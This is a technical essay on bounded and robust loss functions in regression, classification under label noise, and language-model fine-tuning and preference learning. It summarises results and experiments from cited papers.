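The closest equivalent of 0-1 error in regression counts a prediction as wrong if it misses by more than a fixed amount b. Minimising this count means finding the line whose band of half-width b covers the most points. Like the error count for labels, this count corresponds to a noise model, at least when all measurements fall within a fixed range. If the noise has one constant density inside the band and a lower constant density outside it, ordinary Bayes gives the same posterior as the count, with η equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the inner density to the outer density.

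The count depends only on which side of the limit each residual falls, so its estimates converge with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. Huber notes the same slow rate for a related method, the mean of the shortest interval that contains half the data. Least median of squares, a regression method from the 1980s, grew out of that idea. It finds the narrowest band that covers half the points.

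Giving up so much information would be easier to defend if it made the loss more robust. The table again uses the two bell curves with means 0 and 1, where 0 is the correct mean. It shows the correct mean's average lead after 100 clean points, the most that one bad point can reduce that lead, and how many bad points the clean ones outweigh.

| Loss | Lead after 100 clean points | Most one bad point can take away | Bad points outweighed |
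|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 50 | no limit | 0 |
| Absolute | 37 | 1.0 | 36 |
| Huber | 39 | 1.3 | 29 |
| Tukey's biweight | 36 | 1.3 | 27 |
| Density power, β = 0.25 | 27 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Band of half-width 1 | 21 | 1.0 | 20 |

The band count has the strictest upper bound of any loss in the table, yet it tolerates the fewest bad points of any robust loss, and changing the width of its band barely helps. Absolute error tolerates the most, even though it is unbounded. When two hypotheses are close together, tolerance depends on how fast the loss changes between them, and bounding the loss itself adds little.

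### Extreme inputs

Sensitivity to extreme inputs is a second weakness of Huber's loss, as it is of logistic regression. For a line y = sx, the derivative of a point's loss with respect to the slope s is −ψ(r) × x. Huber's loss limits ψ(r) but not x, so a point with an extreme x can still have a large effect on the slope.

Suppose a hundred points lie exactly on y = x, half at x = 1 and half at x = −1, and one bad point has x = 100 and y = 0. Least squares gives a slope of 1/101, about 0.01. The line is so flat that every residual, including the bad point's, has a size of 0.99. Huber's loss gives exactly the same slope, because it equals squared error for residuals below its threshold of 1.345.

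Tukey's loss is lowest at the correct slope of 1, where the good points fit perfectly and the bad one adds the maximum loss of 3.66. At a slope of 1/101, the total is 47. But 1/101 is a local minimum, so an algorithm that starts from the least-squares fit will stay there. Statisticians often start instead from a slow, highly resistant fit such as least median of squares, then improve it with a more efficient loss. A band count is also lowest at the correct slope if the half-width is 0.5. With a half-width of 1, its minimum is at the nearly flat line, which covers all 101 points.

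Giving less weight to extreme inputs, the remedy described earlier for logistic regression, can discard a lot of information when the outcomes at those inputs are reliable. If the point at x = 100 had been a valid measurement with normal noise, it would have carried a hundred times as much information about the slope as the other hundred points together. Tukey's loss keeps that information, provided the search starts near the right line.

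How much protection against bad data a regression method should have is a matter of judgement. Least median of squares has a breakdown point near 50%, meaning that it can withstand nearly half the data being bad. Huber blames Tukey's emphasis on heavy tails for some of the exaggerated importance people later gave to such methods. He thinks insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as using one below 5% without thinking.

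## Bounded losses in classification and what they cost in efficiency

In regression, Huber's and Tukey's losses give up only about 5% of efficiency on clean data. Using the error count as the loss in classification gives up far more, and the share of the information it wastes grows with the sample size.

### What an error count leaves out

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.9 in every case. One hypothesis gives it probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. Both predict that the event will happen, so they make exactly the same errors. Log-loss separates them, on average, by

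0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats per case.

After 100 cases, an ordinary Bayesian update typically favours the correct hypothesis by nearly 7 billion to one, while an update with 0-1 loss leaves the prior odds unchanged.

A 0-1 update therefore does not give calibrated probabilities. It may lead to the right predictions, but when hypotheses make the same predictions with different confidence, their relative weights depend only on the prior. This matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having it is above 10%, but a classifier fitted by counting errors identifies only patients whose chance is above 50%. The analyst could count each missed illness as nine errors, but would have to refit the classifier whenever that ratio changed. With log-loss, the analyst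 can estimate the probabilities once and choose the threshold later.

### Cube-root convergence

In 1975 the econometrician Charles Manski proposed choosing the linear rule that makes the fewest errors, a method known as the maximum score estimator. In his model, a person's choice is 1 if b·x + u is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Here x is a list of inputs, b is a list of unknown weights, and u is unobserved noise whose median is 0 for every x. The model assumes almost nothing else about the noise, which may be much larger for some people than for others. Doubling all the weights changes no predictions, so the data can determine only the direction of b.

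Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that the error in the maximum score estimate shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*. With logistic regression, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2) if the model is right. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times the data with maximum score, compared with a hundred times with logistic regression.

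The cube root is easiest to derive with one input variable and a classifier that predicts 1 above some threshold. Suppose the true chance of a 1 rises smoothly through 1/2 at the correct threshold. Moving the threshold a small distance δ from there changes the predictions for only the roughly nδ data points in between. Each of these has a chance of being 1 that is within about δ of 1/2, so the move adds only about nδ² errors on average, while chance alone changes the count by about √(nδ). The move becomes detectable once nδ² exceeds √(nδ), which requires δ to be larger than about n^(−1/3).

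Logistic regression also uses the observations far from the threshold. The average change in total log-loss is again about nδ², but each observation's log-loss changes only in proportion to δ, so the chance variation in the total is about √n × δ. We can then detect any δ above about n^(−1/2).

For example, suppose the input x has a standard normal distribution and the chance of a 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so the correct threshold is 0. With 1,000 observations, the threshold that misclassifies the fewest has a standard error of about 0.18 according to large-sample theory, compared with 0.07 for logistic regression. Logistic regression would reach a standard error of 0.18 with about 160 observations, so minimizing the error count has an efficiency of 16%. With a million observations, the efficiency is 1.6%.

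Uncertainty is also harder to measure, because the distribution of the maximum score estimate doesn't approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, and the ordinary bootstrap, which refits the rule to resampled data, gives invalid results.

In 1992 Joel Horowitz replaced the jump in the error count with a smooth step that gets steeper as the sample grows. The estimation error then shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+1)), where s measures how smooth the noise distribution is. This rate is n^(−2/5) for s = 2 and approaches n^(−1/2) for very smooth noise. In *The ET Interview* (2024), Horowitz says that the smoothed estimator needs stronger assumptions than Manski's. Horowitz also found that no method can beat this rate in the worst case, so the slow convergence comes partly from assuming so little about the noise, and not only from counting errors. Logistic regression converges faster because it assumes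 the exact shape of the noise distribution.

Liu and colleagues look for conditions under which logistic loss finds the right direction at the faster rate even if the curve isn't logistic. One condition is that the chance of a 1 depends on the inputs only through b·x and crosses 1/2 where b·x is 0. The other is that, given b·x, the expected value of any other weighted sum of the inputs is proportional to b·x. Normally distributed inputs centred on zero satisfy the second condition, but many real inputs, such as a mix of ages and yes-or-no answers, may not.

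### When the error rate falls faster

A misplaced threshold raises the error rate less than these figures suggest, because the cases it affects are almost equally likely to belong to either class. In the logistic example, missing the best threshold by δ adds about 0.1 × δ² to the error rate. With 1,000 observations, choosing the threshold with the fewest errors on those observations adds 0.3 percentage points on average, while logistic regression adds 0.05. Few users would notice the difference, since even the best threshold misclassifies about a third of cases.

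How fast this extra error shrinks depends on how quickly the chance of a 1 moves away from 1/2. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Gibbs posterior inference on the minimum clinically important difference*, assume that at a small distance δ from the correct threshold, the chance differs from 1/2 by at least a constant times δ^γ, for some number γ. They prove that the error in the estimated threshold then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(1+2γ)). Missing the threshold by δ adds about δ^(1+γ) to the error rate, which gives the last column of the table.

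| How the chance of a 1 crosses 1/2 | γ | Error in the threshold | Extra error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It jumps | 0 | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |
| Like a straight line | 1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| Like a cubic, flat at the threshold | 3 | n^(−1/7) | n^(−4/7) |

Margin conditions are assumptions that limit the share of cases whose chance of a positive label is near 1/2. Without one, the extra error may shrink only like n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size. If the chance jumps across 1/2 at the threshold, counting errors locates the threshold very quickly, because even a small shift away from it produces clear mistakes.

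### Posteriors built on error counts

Converging slowly to the right rule can be better than converging quickly to a wrong one. Jiang and Tanner (2008), in *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining*, give an example with one input, which equals −1 or 1 with probability 1/8 each and is otherwise 0. The label is 1 when the input is nonzero and 0 otherwise. No logistic curve has this shape. By symmetry, the logistic curve closest in KL divergence is flat and gives every input a 25% chance of having label 1, so it always predicts 0 and is wrong 25% of the time.

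The model also contains a curve with slope 1 and intercept −0.7, which predicts 1 only when the input is 1. Its error rate is 12.5%, the lowest possible for a linear rule. But its average log-loss is 0.61, higher than the flat curve's 0.56, so an ordinary Bayesian update rejects it. A loss-based update that uses the error count as its loss favours it.

Using the error count doesn't remove the need for a sensible prior. In another of Jiang and Tanner's examples, every case has exactly one of K features, and each feature has its own weight. If a feature never appears in the data, its weight keeps its prior distribution, and a prior symmetric around zero makes the prediction a random guess. With 100 cases and 10,000 features, the expected error rate is at least 49.5%. They prove that a prior setting most weights to exactly zero can bring the error close to the best attainable.

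Syring and Martin use the same kind of posterior to estimate how much a diagnostic measure has to improve before patients feel a benefit. They define this amount as the cutoff that predicts patients' own reports with the fewest errors. In one simulation of 500 patients, a logistic model was clearly biased and a flexible model of the curve gave a very wide posterior, while the posterior from the error count was concentrated near the true cutoff. In a second simulation, with differently distributed measurements, all three posteriors were near the true cutoff, even though the logistic model was wrong there too.

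Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, remark that no plausible model of the data leads to this posterior. The flipped-label model described earlier leads to exactly this posterior, but it requires the chance of reporting a benefit to be constant on each side of the cutoff and to jump at the cutoff, which is implausible for patients.

### Flipped labels and the best classifier

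For some losses, one kind of labelling error doesn't change which classifier is best. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, consider K labels, each of which is wrong with probability ε, with all K − 1 wrong labels equally likely. Let ℓ(f, k) be the loss of classifier f on a case with recorded label k. Suppose the losses for all possible labels add up to the same constant, whatever f predicts:

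Σₖ ℓ(f, k) = C.

If the true label is y, the losses on the wrong labels add up to C − ℓ(f, y). The expected loss after flipping is therefore

(1 − ε) × ℓ(f, y) + [ε/(K − 1)] × [C − ℓ(f, y)].

Averaging over all cases and collecting terms gives

noisy loss of f = εC/(K − 1) + [1 − εK/(K − 1)] × clean loss of f.

The first term is the same for every classifier. If ε is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of the clean loss is positive, so the classifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. With ten possible labels, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong, because the true label is then still more common than any other single label.

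The loss 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the recorded label, meets the condition that the losses over all K possible labels add up to a constant. The probabilities add up to 1, so the losses add up to K − 1. 0-1 error has the same sum. With log-loss the sum is −Σₖ ln pₖ, which equals K ln K if all the probabilities are equal and grows without limit as any of them approaches zero. Flipped labels therefore add a penalty for confidence under log-loss, which can change the ranking of classifiers.

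*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) had already proved the result for two labels. Researchers have since found a broader class, asymmetric losses, that also tolerates flipped labels as long as correct labels dominate. Losses with a constant sum are a special case of this class, as *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) explains.

Log-loss may not need replacing if the model is flexible enough. Let qₖ be the true chance of label k for some input. After uniform flips, the recorded label is k with probability

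[1 − εK/(K − 1)] × qₖ + ε/(K − 1).

A model that can represent these blurred probabilities will learn them under log-loss, and the most likely label is unchanged. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that neural networks trained on the noisy labels without correction can reach the best possible error rate as the data grow, provided the noise rate is below the same limit of (K − 1)/K.

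Neither result rules out a network memorising wrong labels in a finite data set, because a large enough network can bring both log-loss and 1 − p close to zero on every noisy training label. If 1 − p makes memorisation less likely in practice, the reason must be how the network trains.

### When flips are not uniform

If some inputs are harder to label than others, the factor in front of the clean loss varies from case to case, so the noisy loss gives more weight to the easy inputs. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best classifier still wins if its clean loss is zero. Otherwise, if its clean loss is ρ and the highest flip rate for any input is ε_max, the winner on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most

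ρ / [1 − ε_max K/(K − 1)].

With ten labels, a clean loss of 0.05 and a highest flip rate of 60%, this limit is 0.15.

Wrong labels can also depend on the true class, as when labellers mistake cats for dogs but never for trucks. The theorem for this case again requires a classifier with zero clean loss. It also requires that no single loss exceed C/(K − 1) and that each true label remain more likely than any particular wrong one. If 60% of cats are labelled "dog", changing the loss won't recover the correct labels.

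Flips also make each label less informative. In finite-sample theory, the upper bound on the extra error from limited data grows by a factor of 1/[1 − εK/(K − 1)]. With ten labels (K = 10) and 80% flips (ε = 0.8), the factor is 9. If the bound shrinks like 1/√n, offsetting that factor takes 81 times as many examples.

Ghosh and colleagues flipped training labels and tested the networks on correct ones. With 60% uniform flips, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99.4% to 58.9% with log-loss, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with 1 − p. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with correct training labels was 78.1% for both losses. With 60% flips, it fell to 30.8% with log-loss and 53.3% with 1 − p. The 53.3% is still far below the 78.1% one might expect from the theorem, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the experiment had neither. Squared error on the probabilities is also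 bounded, but its sum over the possible labels isn't constant. It did nearly as well as 1 − p, with 97.7% on the digits and 52.6% on CIFAR-10.

### The difficulty of minimising errors

Most methods for fitting a classifier follow the slope of the loss downhill. An error count has no useful slope, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every prediction the same, and the count jumps when a prediction flips. With a single threshold, the analyst can minimize the count by trying every gap between neighbouring data points, but with many inputs there are far too many rules to try.

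*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find an accurate linear rule, even when one exists, unless P = NP. Suppose the inputs are yes-or-no features, and some rule of the form "predict 1 if all of these features are present" fits 99% of the examples. That rule is itself linear, but finding a linear rule that fits even 51% of the examples is NP-hard. For comparison, always predicting the more common label fits at least 50%.

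*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) shows that an algorithm can't do better by outputting some other kind of classifier either, assuming that certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions are hard. Even with d normally distributed inputs, the time needed to get within δ of the best linear rule's error rate is at least d raised to a power that grows almost like 1/δ². Halving δ therefore roughly quadruples the exponent. These are worst-case results, and the errors in a real data set may be much easier to deal with.

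### Convex substitutes

The usual workaround is to minimise a convex loss instead. For two labels, let s be the classifier's score, signed so that it is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−s)) and hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s). Both are easy to minimise, but they are unbounded because they are convex.

In 2010 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that such substitutes can fail completely when labels flip, a result they restate in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021). The result covers a broad class of smooth convex losses, including logistic loss, and every flip rate between 0 and 1/2. For each loss and flip rate, there is a data set that some linear rule classifies perfectly, but minimising the loss after labels are flipped at that rate gives a rule no better than guessing.

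Four inputs with two features each are enough to show the mechanism. They are (1, 0), (0.01, 0.05) and two copies of (0.01, −0.01). The correct label is always 1, and the model is logistic regression without an intercept. A model with a positive weight on the first feature and zero weight on the second classifies all four inputs correctly.

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, confident predictions incur large losses on the flipped labels, so the first weight stops growing at about 2.3, where the input (1, 0) gets a probability of 0.91. This weight hardly affects the other inputs, whose first feature is only 0.01, so their predictions depend mostly on the second weight. Log-loss is lowest when that weight is about 19, which classifies (0.01, 0.05) correctly but both copies of (0.01, −0.01) incorrectly. The fitted rule is therefore wrong on half the cases. Counting errors on the noisy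 labels would have favoured the rule that uses only the first feature, which has an error rate of 10%, compared with 50% for the fitted rule.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects broad claims that other papers have based on this theorem. One paper calls methods based on convex substitutes "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". The four-input example doesn't support that claim. A model with an intercept, fitted with the same convex loss, would give every input its true 90% chance of a recorded 1 and classify them all correctly. The failure comes from combining the loss with a model that can't represent the noisy probabilities. An intercept wouldn't fix every such data set, but *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) was right to ask whether the loss, the algorithm or the combination caused the failure.

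One convex loss tolerates uniform flips. For two labels, it is the unhinged loss, 1 − s. Changing the label changes the sign of s, so the losses for the two labels always add up to 2. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, study the version for K labels, which is the average score of all the labels minus the score of the recorded one. They prove that among convex losses that treat all labels alike and never rise with the recorded label's score, only this one has a constant sum over the labels, apart from changes of scale and added constants. The main step of the proof is that if the losses add up to a constant, each one equals that constant minus a sum of convex functions, so it is concave as well as convex and must be linear.

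The unhinged loss is unbounded in both directions, so a loss doesn't have to be bounded to tolerate uniform label flips. This tolerance also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. If the overall size of the weights is limited, minimising the unhinged loss for two labels gives weights proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Suppose the correct label is always +1 and the inputs are (1, 10) once and (1, −3) twice. The first feature alone would classify them all correctly. But the sum is (3, 4), which gives (1, −3) a score of 3 − 12 = −9, so the classifier gets two of the three inputs wrong even with no flipped labels.

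### Between log-loss and 1 − p

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses for neural networks:

(1 − p^α)/α, with α above 0 and at most 1.

As α approaches zero, the loss approaches log-loss, and at α = 1 it equals 1 − p. Its maximum is 1/α, or about 1.43 for α = 0.7, the value used in most of the paper's experiments.

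Like the density power loss in regression, this loss multiplies the derivative of log-loss by a power of the probability, here p^α. But it lacks the density power loss's second term, which corrects the resulting bias. If the true chance of label k is qₖ, the lowest expected loss comes from reporting probabilities proportional to qₖ^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.7 and two labels, a network minimizes its expected loss by reporting 94% for a label whose true chance is 70%. In principle, one can undo this distortion by raising the reported probabilities to the power 1 − α and rescaling them to add up to 1.

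At α = 1, the expected loss is 1 − Σₖ qₖpₖ, which is linear in the reported probabilities. The best report therefore gives the most likely label probability 1, and the true probabilities can't be recovered from it. Ghosh and colleagues mistakenly state in an appendix that the minimum is at the true probabilities.

The family also changes how a network learns. The network computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. For each case, the derivative of the loss pushes the recorded label's score up with strength p^α × (1 − p).

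| Probability of the recorded label | Log-loss | α = 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A low probability for a label may mean that the label is wrong or that the network hasn't learned the case yet, and a bounded loss treats both the same way. At the start of training with 100 classes, nearly every label has a probability of about 0.01, so with the loss 1 − p each case pushes about a hundredth as hard as with log-loss. Larger steps would make up for this at first, but the push becomes 25 times as strong by the time the probability reaches 0.5.

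On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, Zhang and Sabuncu reached 39.9% accuracy with log-loss after seven passes through the data. With 1 − p as the loss, the best accuracy in 2,000 passes was 38.3%. Intermediate values of α worked much better. With 40% of the labels flipped uniformly, log-loss gave 48.2% accuracy, 1 − p gave 9.0% and α = 0.7 gave 61.8%.

The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the label errors were mostly between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. At a flip rate of 40% in the affected classes, accuracy was 76.7% with α = 0.7 and 80.1% with log-loss. The paper suggests that when classes are very similar, the network may become confident in the wrong labels, and the loss then no longer gives those labels a low weight.

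They also tried log-loss with a noise model, which does very well if the analyst knows the flip probabilities. When 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class were moved to the next class, it reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for α = 0.7. With flip probabilities estimated from the data, it reached only 34.4%, which is worse than plain log-loss at 42.7%.

### Newer losses

Lemire Paquin and colleagues observe that subtracting a loss's average over all labels always leaves a loss whose sum over labels is constant. Doing this to log-loss gives the unhinged loss. They also combine the unhinged loss with 1 − p to keep the tolerance to flipped labels while avoiding the weak gradient at the start of training. The table gives the accuracies they report on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. In the last column, the flips depend on the true class.

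| Loss | Correct labels | 40% uniform flips | 80% uniform flips | 40% class-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% |
| 1 − p | 16.7% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| (1 − p^α)/α | 61.4% | 56.4% | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Unhinged | 74.7% | 59.9% | 21.0% | 42.6% |
| Unhinged combined with 1 − p | 74.0% | 65.9% | 29.9% | 42.0% |

The combined loss lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points with correct labels and raises it by 18 with 40% uniform flips. The drop might be smaller with other settings, because every loss was tuned for 80% flips and kept the same settings throughout. The losses proposed in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) reached 72% to 73% accuracy with correct CIFAR-100 labels, compared with about 70% for the other robust losses in that paper.

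With class-dependent flips, log-loss did better than all the robust losses in the table, but this depended on the training schedule. The main experiments reduced the step size gradually. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead kept it constant for 95% of training and then divided it by ten, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 65.0% with the combined loss, but only from 45.5% to 49.1% with log-loss. Comparing losses under a single schedule can therefore be misleading.

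Human labellers' errors are neither uniform nor fully determined by the class. On a version of CIFAR-100 with real human labels, the combined loss reached 59.4% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for the best earlier robust loss tested and 54.3% for the unhinged loss. On WebVision, a collection of images from the web, the loss (1 − p^α)/α reached 59.4%, slightly below log-loss at 61.2%. Subtracting the loss's average over the labels and adding a layer that normalises the scores raised accuracy to 74.0%.

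## Bounded losses in language-model fine-tuning and preference learning

The image classifiers in the last section learned from scratch, so a low probability early in training mostly meant that the network hadn't learned the case yet. Fine-tuning starts from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so a low probability is more often a sign that the training example is wrong.

### Where the weight goes

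A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first pretrain the model on general text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on example answers, such as worked solutions to maths problems. Both stages usually use log-loss, summed over the tokens.

As in classification, log-loss pushes up a token's score with strength 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, while the bounded loss 1 − p, written here as −p, does so with strength p(1 − p). Suppose 90% of the tokens in an answer have probability 0.95 and the other 10% have probability 0.05. The unlikely tokens then supply 68% of the total push under log-loss, but only 10% under −p.

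An unlikely token may be a mistake in the example, an arbitrary choice of wording, or something the developers want to teach, such as the name of a new product.

One early way to deal with faulty examples was to drop them. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, studied Gigaword, a data set for training models to write news headlines. They checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model had to summarise. One headline mentioned Thursday, for example, although the text named no day. A model can reduce its loss on such headlines only by learning to make up details. Their average log-loss was 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest.

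Loss truncation starts with ordinary training on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to quality. It then skips the examples with the highest log-loss, up to a fixed share c, which was 60% for Gigaword. Human raters gave the resulting headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for the best method based on ordinary training and 3.63 for headlines written by people. However, Kang and Hashimoto had sampled many headlines from their model and kept only the 10% with the lowest log-loss. They didn't apply this filter to the ordinarily trained model in the survey, so the training loss may not explain the whole gain.

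They also prove that the squared total variation distance between the model and the data is at most half the KL divergence from the truncated data, plus 2c + c². With c = 0.6, the last two terms alone come to 1.56. The distance can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative for their main experiment.

### Changing only the loss

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, kept every example and changed the loss on each token. Their experiments cover 27 benchmarks in seven domains. For the main comparison, they chose three tasks according to how well pretrained models already predicted the training answers:

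- **Mathematics:** 67,000 worked solutions, whose tokens had an average probability of 0.76 to 0.81 before fine-tuning.
- **Medicine:** 23,000 questions with reasoning, at 0.50 to 0.59.
- **Puzzles:** 40,000 generated puzzles that ask for words drawn in large letters made of keyboard symbols, at 0.01 to 0.07.

Li and colleagues trained each model for one pass over the data, with the same settings for both losses. For mathematics, they also tried log-loss excluding tokens with probability below 0.2. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

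| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | −log p | −log p, only tokens at 0.2 or above | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.48 | 37.99 | – | 36.29 |
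| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | – | 45.89 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.59 | 35.13 | – | 35.02 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | – | 33.83 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 1.08 | – | 0.00 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.34 | – | 0.00 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.60 | – | 0.00 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | – | 0.00 |

In mathematics, leaving out the unlikely tokens did about as well as using −p as the loss, so those tokens account for most of log-loss's disadvantage. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the tenth of tokens that had the highest probability before fine-tuning, which gave better results than training on all tokens with ordinary log-loss.

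In medicine, the averages differ by less than two points, but scores on individual tests differ more. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 32% with log-loss and 45% with −p on one set of questions, but 52% with log-loss and 42% with −p on another.

On the puzzles, fine-tuning with −p was worse than no fine-tuning. On a looser measure that gives credit for similar strings, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.9 before fine-tuning, 82.5 after training with log-loss and 10.2 after training with −p. The correct tokens were so unlikely at the start that −p produced almost no gradient to raise their probability.

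Other domains fit the same pattern. A model pretrained on a lot of code averaged 77.8% on programming tests with −p and 74.7% with log-loss. On questions in seven languages that are rare in pretraining data, including Wolof and Zulu, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 11.5% with −p and 16.1% with log-loss. In general instruction following, the −p version won 41% of head-to-head comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues attribute this rise to the larger models' greater ability, but they also used training steps 50 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

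Sampling temperature is another possible explanation for the mathematics scores. Li and colleagues sampled each mathematics answer at temperature 1, which draws every token at random according to its probability. For medicine and the puzzles, they used temperature 0, which always takes the most likely token. Training with −p concentrates probability on the most likely token, so it should help more at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature of a model trained with log-loss might therefore produce some of the same gain in mathematics.

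### Prior knowledge and wrong tokens

Li and colleagues attribute their results to how much information about a task the pretrained model already contains. Their theorem also depends on how many of the training tokens are wrong.

The theorem compares how fast log-loss and −p raise the probability of the correct token at the start of training, in an idealised network. For a weak model, which gives every token the same probability, log-loss is faster unless almost every recorded token is wrong. For a strong model, the probabilities of the correct token and the recorded token add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, and −p is faster only if the share of wrong recorded tokens exceeds a threshold. If every recorded token is correct, log-loss is faster for both models, because its gradient towards the correct token is larger.

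A choice between two tokens shows how the threshold depends on the model. Suppose the model gives the correct token probability p, and a share ε of the examples record the other token. The average push towards the correct token is

1 − p − ε with log-loss, and p(1 − p)(1 − 2ε) with −p.

As long as ε is below one half, the push from −p is larger when

ε > (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

The threshold error rate is 1.2% for p = 0.9 and 31% for p = 0.6. At p = 0.5 it reaches 50%, so −p has no advantage at any error rate below that. −p therefore helps when the model is usually right, even if errors are rare, but log-loss is the better choice when the model is only guessing.

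Qwen2.5-14B could answer over 80% of a set of multiple-choice science questions before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it. After fine-tuning on correct labels, it scored 95.0% with log-loss and 93.4% with −p. After fine-tuning on labels with some errors added, it scored 27.0% with log-loss and 91.6% with −p. Li and colleagues class the clean version as a weak-model task and the noisy version as a strong-model task, although the model and the questions are the same. Their scale therefore depends on both the model's ability and the quality of the labels.

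The drop to 27% is also surprisingly large. Li and colleagues describe the added noise as small, and random guessing among four answers would score 25%. As the last section showed, uniform flips shouldn't change which answer is most likely under log-loss, at least with enough data. So the errors may have followed a pattern, or the training may have gone wrong in some other way.

### Later tests and objections

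Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared −p with log-loss on Qwen and Llama models that learned from another model's step-by-step solutions. The −p loss did better on simple solutions but fell well behind as solutions became more complex, possibly because long solutions contain many steps that a small model would rarely produce but needs to learn. The rule that −p suits mathematics therefore does not always hold. Yu and colleagues used the same training settings for both losses, so tuning the settings separately for each loss might narrow the gap.

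They also found that a wrong final answer in a training example does little harm. From 3,000 maths problems, they collected 22,222 solutions with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones, and trained separate models on each set. On maths tests, the models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. A solution with one arithmetic slip can still contain hundreds of useful tokens, so it makes sense to be careful about dropping whole examples.

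Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, argue against any fixed loss of this kind because a low probability can come from either a gap in the model's knowledge or a conflict with something it has already learned. Their method adjusts the loss according to how the model's probability is distributed over all the tokens. If the probability is spread out, the loss is close to log-loss and the recorded token gets nearly full weight. If the model puts almost all its probability on a different token, the loss moves towards −p and the recorded token gets much less weight.

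The reported results across seven models are better than those of log-loss in nearly every domain. But the method relies on the model's confidence. If the model is confidently wrong, the method treats a correct training token as a conflict and gives it little weight.

### Flipped preferences

Developers also train models on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, treats each comparison as a case for logistic regression. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. If w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, the score is

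g = b × {log [π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log [π(l)/π_ref(l)]},

where b is a positive constant. The score is high when training has raised the probability of w much more than that of l. The model's probability for the recorded preference is q = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), and the loss is −log q.

Apart from the constant b, the derivative pushes w up and l down with strength 1 − q. When the model gives the correct preference a probability of 0.99, a correctly labelled pair pushes with strength 0.01. But if the annotator clicked on the wrong response, q is 0.01, and the pair pushes in the wrong direction with strength 0.99, which can cancel the push from 99 correctly labelled pairs.

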